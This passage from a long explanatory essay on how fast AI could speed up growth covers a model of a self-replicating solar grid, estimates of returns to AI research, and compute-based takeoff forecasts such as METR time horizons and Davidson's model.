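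The factories also limit how fast a smaller grid can grow. The local design without storage has a T₀ of 1.7 days, compared with the 10.4 days above, and would double in little more than a day if the factories were left out. Including them raises its doubling time to 6.7 days, about half that of the larger grid.

### Delays and the wait for sunrise

So far the calculation assumes that energy spent on construction produces power immediately. A delay of τ days before the panel starts working multiplies the cost by e^(gτ), so for a simple system with free factories, the limit becomes:

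gTe^(gτ) = 1

With a payback time of 10.4 days and an average delay of 2.4 days, the maximum growth rate falls from 35 to 29 a year. Delays matter more when the payback time is short. For the local grid without storage, again assuming free factories, an average delay of 1.8 days cuts the maximum from 210 to 109 a year.

Binder gets these short delays by assuming that all the factories are in one place and that robots always have the next part ready. Most manufacturing steps then take hours. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week but accounts for only 4% of the energy.

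Better factories cannot remove the delay caused by the day-night cycle. Panels that robots finish installing at sunset produce nothing until morning. Installation and the wait for sunrise delay about two-thirds of the energy in the system by one to two days. As the payback time approaches zero, this delay increasingly determines how fast the system can grow.

Factories take longer to build than panels. Binder allows two to three weeks for most of them and up to five for aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Here are the results for his four main designs, with factories included:

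| Design | T₀ (days) | K (days²) | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no storage | 1.7 | 77 | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Local, with storage | 4.3 | 66 | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 443 | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 154 | 13 days | 16 days |

Moving materials between sites adds more time, and they make two or three such moves between the mine and the finished grid. Even with twelve days of waiting and transport at every link in the supply chain, Binder finds doubling times of about ten days to a month.

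Building a factory in three weeks would be about eight times faster than Tesla built its Shanghai factory. If the energy for every factory had to be used an average of six months in advance, the delay Binder assumed for buildings in the first part of his series, the 1,000-kilometre design would double in about six weeks. That is much slower than 16 days but still more than ten times faster than the 17 months for the solar economy using present technology.

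### Where the estimate is weakest

Binder published this work on LessWrong, an online forum, without peer review. He used Claude Opus 4.7 to help design the grid and Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the factories' size and construction time. He advises against taking the precise numbers too seriously but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust, because the energy is spread over many components. A mistake in one component would therefore have a limited effect, but the payback time could still be wrong if the design left something out or if most of the estimates were too optimistic.

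He checks the factory estimates against government data. Most of his designs have breakeven times between one and six times shorter than those of similar industries today. Delivery vehicles are the main exception, with a breakeven time 19 times shorter, partly because they run around the clock. If he gives the factories and their suppliers as much capital as their counterparts have today, the 1,000-kilometre design doubles in 32 days instead of 13. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on unusually light factories, but it does not test the list of materials for the grid.

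Some of the technology is also unproven. Manufacturers have not yet made the two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale. Binder assumes an efficiency of 25%, which is the top of the range he considers realistic for a full panel; the laboratory record for a small cell is 28%. Researchers have run one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. If it failed, switching to simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%.

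Durability matters little because the grid would grow so fast that most of it would always be new. If every part wore out after 30 days, the 1,000-kilometre design would still double in about 16 days before counting delays, compared with 13 if nothing wore out. Failing to mass-produce the panels would limit growth much more than short panel lifetimes would.

Minerals would become scarce at larger scales. At 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, the design would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a different perovskite could avoid caesium. Tin would run short before 1,000 terawatts. Binder's figures suggest that copper would run out when panels covered less than a third of the world's land, unless aluminium replaced it. Covering all land would produce about 6,000 terawatts and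 take 5,270 million tonnes of copper, while he puts world resources at 1,500 million. He nevertheless says copper would become a problem only after panels covered most of the land. Because the components last only a year, the economy would have to recycle almost everything to keep the grid running.

Growth at this speed would also be brief, because going from 18 terawatts to 6,000 terawatts takes 8.4 doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days per doubling.

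The most serious doubt is whether the rest of the economy could keep up. With present methods, machine tools have a payback time of 29 days, so they could not double in less than about 20 days, even with unlimited energy. The economy as a whole would take much longer, about five and a half months, even if energy were unlimited. A fast solar grid could therefore raise the growth rate of an all-solar economy from 0.48 to at most about 1.5 a year. Faster growth would require redesigning the other industries as radically as the grid.

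Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. His calculation is best read as showing that energy need not prevent the economy from doubling in weeks, not that the economy could double that fast.

### Algae and nanotechnology

Living things can reproduce much faster than Binder's grid. Algae are a fairer comparison than Davidson and Hadshar's rats and fruit flies because algae capture their own energy from sunlight. The fastest-growing kinds double every couple of hours in good conditions.

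Small size is part of the reason. As Forethought points out, a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can absorb more material for its weight. But algae don't generate electricity, form large rigid structures or send energy over long distances, and Binder concludes that nothing like them could power an industrial economy.

Advanced nanotechnology might combine the growth rate of algae with the abilities of machines. But if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, its batteries and cables would face the same physical limits as ordinary ones, and Binder expects it would still take weeks to double. A system that did all its work where it collected sunlight would not need to transmit power. The thickness of its panels would then limit how fast it could grow, and he cannot rule out an energy supply that doubles every few days.

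## What returns to intelligence each model assumes

Binder's solar grid, which could double in about two weeks, would exist only after AI systems had done decades' worth of engineering. How soon they could finish that work depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much further improvement a given gain in capability yields. The phrase covers three relationships:

- More research effort produces better AI. If AI does the research, this determines whether its progress can feed itself.
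- Better AI produces better physical technology, such as cheaper robots or solar panels with a shorter energy payback time.
- Better AI produces more economic output, because it can do more of the work or do the same work better.

A model can assume high returns in one of these and none in another. For example, research might keep producing smarter AI even if the smartest engineer could do little to speed up an aluminium smelter.

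### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's argument into a question about the return on each round of investment. An AI could invest its cognitive work in making larger, faster or better-designed minds, which could then do the same.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k stays above 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

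At that value of k, the neutron count doubles about every 1,155 generations. Most neutrons appear immediately, but 0.6% appear later, and k stayed above 1 only because of these late neutrons. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the length of a generation as well as on k.

Fermi could calculate k in advance because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to do the same for AI, but he described three broad possibilities:

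- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. If a million units of work improve an AI by their natural logarithm, the gain is about 14 units. Reinvesting those 14 units adds only another 0.00001.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted economic doubling times of between a month and a year.
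- **Explosion (k far above 1).** An AI rewrites its own software and gets access to more computers, so it can improve quickly without waiting for new chip factories.

His argument for an explosion draws on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that large gains in intelligence do not need exponentially more effort. He admits that this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified. The evidence is also indirect, since natural selection and software research improve minds in very different ways. He wanted theorists to write down explicit return curves that historical data could contradict, and researchers have since tried to do this for AI software.

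### Doublings per doubling

The usual measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It describes only the first of the three relationships, how research effort improves AI.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last one, and the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research, so it takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

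In this simple case, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Here are the results if the first doubling takes one year:

| r | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 2.5 years |

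If X in the growth law is software efficiency, then p = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 1.2 gives a p of about 1.17. The two quantities are equal only at 1, and p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a new estimate of r to those of Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Davidson and Tom Houlden, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Ege Erdil and colleagues:

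| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |

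Most central values are above 1, but most ranges include 1. Davidson and Houlden's range spans every row of the earlier table, from a software explosion within a few years to no explosion at all. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

The uncertainty comes mostly from measuring software progress. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. The 0.92 pools four estimates, and using them one at a time gives very different answers:

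| Measure of software progress | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the size of the training run | 0.09 | 0.10 |

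The last row comes from a study that retrained older models with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. This is a serious problem for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, because gains that required ever larger training runs may not continue on fixed hardware.

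Dividing by staff numbers may also make r look too high, because it attributes all the progress to staff when AI companies also gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments over the same period. How much lower r would be on fixed hardware depends on how easily researchers can substitute for experiments, and estimates of that vary widely.

A model of efficiency also errs by understating takeoff. Ord points out that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter, he regards such a model as something of a lower bound.

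### A second condition

In standard models of research, quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that these models imply enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. He holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed.

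His model has one variable for the level of AI technology, A, and five constants:

- **β (beta)** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research output stays the same, a 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate of A by β%.
- **λ (lambda)** measures how well research effort adds up. A 1% rise in research output speeds up progress by λ%. It is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.
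- **η (eta)** is the efficiency gain. A 1% rise in A increases the work done per unit of compute by η%.
- **μ (mu)** is the capability gain. A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%.
- **σ (sigma)** is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he assumes is between 0 and 1.

AI progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β

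λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires the AI workforce to grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Dividing both sides by β gives λη/β > 1, where λη/β is the r discussed above. The second condition requires the tasks only humans can do to shrink fast enough not to hold back the rest. It is easier to meet when σ is high, because progress on some tasks can then make up for slow progress on others.

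Suppose λ = 1, η = 1.2, μ = 0.5, σ = 0.4 and β = 1. The first condition holds because 1 × 1.2 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The second fails because 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.6.

If A rises tenfold, the same chips do about 16 times as much work, and the human-only share of tasks falls to 32% of its former level. Even with unlimited AI labour, the fixed human staff limits how much research can be done, and this limit rises 6.8-fold. But further progress becomes ten times harder, so the maximum growth rate falls by about a third, and by another third with the next tenfold rise in A. An estimate based only on r, which is 1.2 here, would wrongly predict an explosion.

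The result is sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.61, the central value in Tadepalli, the second threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.39, and the same capability gain would be enough.

Capability gains cannot sustain an explosion without efficiency gains either. If AI learns to do more tasks but each chip does no more work, the same AI workforce is spread across more tasks. Research output can never exceed the combined labour of humans and AI systems.

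Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power.

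These figures give a capability return, λμ/((1 − σ)β), of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The efficiency return is only 1.07. When he draws 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, the results are:

| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it has the lower return in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. Both conditions hold in 85% of the draws where efficiency progress is in the fastest fifth, and in none where it is in the slowest fifth.

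The capability estimate may be too generous. If each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work, five doublings leave about 1% of it. Five doublings would take less than two years at the recent pace, which includes the effect of more hardware. METR's tasks have a measurable length and a clear result, and AI may be slower to automate the parts of research that have neither.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and never allows AI to automate research completely. Under full automation, no human-only tasks would remain to hold back progress, and the condition for acceleration would again be that r exceeds 1.

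### Generation time

Tadepalli's conditions also determine whether A becomes infinite at a definite date, because his equations treat improvement as continuous. Ord argues that improvement happens in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one, so each generation takes time.

Counting generations makes a singularity much harder to reach. It requires two things:

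1. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. Capability must grow without limit over those generations.

Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting the first requirement. If generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time is infinite. But if the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years.

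Two invented series show the difference. In the first, each generation takes a year and adds the square of current capability. In the second, each generation takes half as long as the one before but adds only 1 to capability.

| Generations completed | Fixed: years elapsed | Fixed: capability | Halving: years elapsed | Halving: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
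| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,806 | 1.875 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.938 | 6 |
| Infinitely many | never | – | 2 | infinite |

The fixed series grows enormously fast but is finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule, dX/dt = X², reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has reached 2. The halving series reaches infinity after two years despite its tiny gains.

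The halving series also shows why a singularity in a model may have little bearing on the real world. By the 26th generation, each cycle takes less than a second, yet capability is still only 27. Any realistic minimum on generation time would stop this series long before its capability became impressive, while the fixed series would pass a million in its fifth year.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a more natural route to a singularity. In his model, AI systems do the research that doubles computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord notes that this ignores the time it takes to manufacture chips and the growing amounts of labour and capital that faster chips have required.

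He thinks generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum. If each generation then improves capability by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential at a much higher rate than before. He expects an explosion to pass through four phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, accelerating growth as AI shortens each generation, fast exponential growth once generation times reach their minimum, and a plateau.

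Software cycles have the lowest minimum. Forethought compares the time lags in three feedback loops and estimates how likely each would be to accelerate by itself after full automation, again leaving out human obstacles:

| What AI improves | Main time lag | Doublings of output per doubling of input | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 1.2 | About 50% |
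| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | About 5 in the past | About 65% |
| Number of chips | Years to build factories | 1 or more | About 80% |

The loops that are more likely to accelerate also take longer to complete. If software stalled, AI progress could still accelerate through better chips and more of them, but it would start slowly. Forethought estimates about a 90% chance that all three loops together would accelerate.

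Growth in a physical loop can therefore accelerate, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure and a new chip factory needs time to bring its defect rate down. Better technology might avoid any one of these delays, but building a machine will always take some time. The learning-curve formula for robots goes to infinity only because it leaves out this minimum build time.

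The minimum also limits how much intelligence can speed up physical growth. In the earlier example, an economy with a half-year construction delay grows at 0.70 a year. If much smarter engineers made its capital 1,000 times more productive but could not shorten the delay, growth would rise only 13-fold, to about 9.3 a year. From there, shortening the delay to a week would raise growth far more than another 1,000-fold gain in productivity.

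Ord also concludes that no estimate of r from a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on the whole future path of returns and generation times. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later. He stresses that AI could be dangerous even without a singularity. If it made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

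### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that returns would stay high long enough for self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He uses one of Bostrom's models to show how much this claim assumes. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such growth is implausible enough to need very strong evidence, which its defenders have not provided, though he does not call it physically impossible.

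One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the power of their hardware about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell 18-fold, so they needed far more labour and capital to keep pace.

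The usual reply is that models of AI progress already account for new ideas getting harder to find. In Tadepalli's model, the parameter β makes each new idea harder to find. Growth can still accelerate because AI progress automatically enlarges the research workforce, unlike human progress in chipmaking. Ord shows that even a standard growth model with diminishing returns can produce a singularity once better software means more AI researchers.

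Thorstad's own chip example supports this reply. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, over 43 years in which hardware doubled about 21.5 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, in line with Forethought's figure. Acceleration is possible despite falling research productivity as long as this ratio stays above 1, and five is far above it. However, the estimate covers all the inputs to chip research, and the return to thinking alone would be lower.

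Thorstad makes a stronger argument about what the doublings measure. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies a quantity by about 33 million, and he questions whether AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in any useful sense. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, he thinks better hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence, while Bostrom assumes improvement gets easier as a system becomes more powerful.

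This objection also applies to r. An r above 1 means that a fixed set of chips can run a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, but it does not show that those researchers would become vastly more intelligent than people.

Thorstad is also right that acceleration has to last. World population growth accelerated for a long time and then slowed, and r could likewise fall below 1 once AI systems have found the easier improvements. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, a software explosion slows only after a roughly thousandfold gain. Thorstad's argument is therefore better evidence against unlimited growth than against a short, very fast burst.

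### Models that need little further intelligence

Most of this dispute hardly affects Binder's calculation of how fast industry could reproduce itself, because the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* requires machines to be as good as the workers they replace but not to improve beyond that.

By his figures, cheaper intelligence would add little to growth. Making robots and computing free would raise his round-the-clock growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. So if better software did nothing except make AI labour cheaper, even unlimited improvement could raise the growth rate by only about 8%. In a software model, by contrast, changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for ten doublings from 25 years to about six.

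The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which AI also improves how factories are run, assumes slightly higher returns to intelligence. Ideas that only save labour add little, because labour is already cheap. To speed up growth much, an improvement has to reduce the capital or materials that production needs.

The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

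The models therefore depend on different kinds of returns:

| Model | From research effort to better AI | From better AI to physical technology | From better AI to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion | r must exceed 1 | None needed | None needed |
| Binder, present production methods | None after full automation | None | AI replaces workers |
| Binder, best existing and past methods | None after full automation | Small | AI also runs factories better |
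| Davidson and Hadshar, industrial explosion | None after full automation | Costs fall with experience | AI directs workers, then replaces them |
| Binder, fast solar grid | Not modelled | Very large | Not modelled |

Assuming no returns to intelligence after full automation is still demanding, because researchers must first build AI and robots that can do essentially every job. The returns to research determine how long that takes, and Binder's calculation starts only after that. If r were 0.4, progress could slow down before AI reached full automation, and the industrial explosion might never begin. But if AI reached full automation before progress slowed, a low r afterwards would not stop the factories from multiplying.

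The fast solar grid needs much more from AI, because engineers would have to cut the energy payback time of solar electricity more than 50-fold. A high r would mean more AI engineers working on the problem, but they would still have to build and test their designs and show that some components could last a year outdoors.

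## Accounts based on compute

Estimates of r describe how fast AI labour could multiply, but they don't show what that labour could do. In compute-based accounts, forecasters infer this from effective compute. Some extrapolate past trends, while others add feedback, so that AI speeds up the research and investment that produce more effective compute.

### Trends in training compute

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a similar growth rate, 4.4-fold a year, for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010.

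Part of this growth cannot last. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI projects that runs could last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036) and considers longer runs unlikely. The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once that share is large, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world produces chips.

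Training compute has grown fivefold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and longer training runs account for another factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.4 probably comes mostly from the rising share of chips used in each run. This split is rough because the trends cover different years. But if run length and share both stopped rising, training compute would grow only 2.5-fold a year unless chip production sped up.

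### From compute to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. A single test is useful only for a short time, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index, which links the tests through the models that have taken several of them. They assume that:

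score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests showed that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a test with an α of 4, a year of progress at that rate would raise a score from 50% to 90%, and a second year to 99%.

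The scores measure only how far apart the models are, so the scale is arbitrary. The published index fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 166. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

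Capability on this scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so exponential growth in compute produces a straight line over time. An acceleration would make the line steeper. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times faster. But when they tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average.

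Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate algorithmic progress. Within each of three generations of LLaMA models, Meta used the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute, so the differences in capability show the effect of compute alone. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how strongly capability depends on compute. Extra compute raised capability much less in the LLaMA 3.1 models than in the two earlier generations, and they do not know why.

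Multiplying the two central rates implies that effective compute grows about 30-fold a year, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. Using the low and high ends of the range for algorithmic progress gives fivefold and 250-fold growth. The calculation assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, but the study of retrained models described earlier found that most gains depend heavily on scale.

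Time horizons express capability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve of how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their figures, ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about four times as long, and a rise in capability scores of 0.55 units a year doubles it about every four months.

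A system with a two-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do every job a person could do in two hours. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times on these tasks know no more about the project than a new contractor would. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

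The measurements also become unreliable once a system can do nearly all the tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) presents new METR results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The systems did much worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered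 none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar weakness. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems at OpenAI and Google can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. The length of task that AI systems at OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. The comparison is uncontrolled, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI system, but these tasks are closer than METR's to the work that AI would have to take over for research to run without people.

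Effective compute predicts performance on well-defined tasks quite well, but it is a much weaker guide to how soon AI could choose research directions or judge whether a result matters.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson built feedback into a compute-based account. He first estimated the gap in effective compute between training AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and training AI that could do all of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 operations to 10^36 with 2020 algorithms. He considered any gap between one and eight orders of magnitude plausible.

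The evidence for the size of the gap was indirect. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. An extrapolation from brain size, which Davidson himself called heroic, gave a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a tenfold larger brain might add 120 points. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train, which implies a gap of two orders of magnitude.

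Davidson then estimated how fast investment would close the gap. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. He expected investment to surge once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Companies would then triple the largest run's share of the world's computing each year until it reached a limit. Effective compute would grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. At an average of 0.5, crossing the gap would take eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave about 12 years.

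Partial automation speeds this up. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles research output. AI systems might also do far more of their half than people did, but the human half would still limit the total. If AI does a share x of the tasks, Davidson's assumptions imply that output rises by a factor between:

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2. Automating 50% speeds it up by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating 75% by a factor of 4 to 64. The upper figures assume unlimited AI labour and an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. Faster research leads to more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and this feedback shortens the 12 years to about five.

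When Davidson ran the model with many combinations of plausible inputs, the median takeoff took about three years, and 80% of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Takeoff tended to be faster when advanced AI needed less compute, because the gap was smaller and companies could cross much of it just by devoting more of the world's existing chips to one training run.

Davidson's model has no separate term for energy, but it includes physical capital, which more cognitive work cannot replace. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would raise GDP only about sixfold without additional capital. The model also leaves out data and most delays in putting AI to use, and including them would tend to lengthen takeoff.

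### How the inputs have aged

Most of the trends that Davidson used have turned out faster than he assumed.

| Input | Davidson (2023), after the surge in investment | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | Doubles every 4.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years at first | Doubles every 1.7 years |
| World spending on computing | Doubles every 3 years | AI chips only: doubles about every 16 months |
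| Effective compute in the largest run | Grows 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then 0.4 | Grows about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year |

The recent figure for spending comes from dividing the 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold by the 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar.

Growth of 1.5 orders of magnitude a year would close a 10,000-fold gap in 2.7 years, even if AI did nothing to speed up research. It would take 5.7 years if algorithms were not improving, and 1.7 years if they were improving 50-fold a year. On Ho and colleagues' capability scores, a 10,000-fold increase corresponds to only about one and a half times the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That seems a small improvement for going from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it, so the gap may be larger than Davidson's best guess.

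Estimates of how close the Grok 4 training run came to the threshold for automating 20% of tasks depend heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years before the surge. At that rate, five years of progress would make the run equivalent to 2 × 10^27 operations with 2020 algorithms, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. With sixfold progress each year, it would be equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 operations, or 1/26 of the threshold. With 50-fold progress each year, it would exceed the threshold by a factor of more than 1,000.

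Davidson knew that most measurements showed faster progress, but he chose a slower rate because algorithms might improve more slowly for general AI than for a particular test. The weak results on judgment support his caution, so the newer figures do not simply replace his, but they do show that the slow growth he assumed in computing and investment is out of date.

### Evidence of feedback so far

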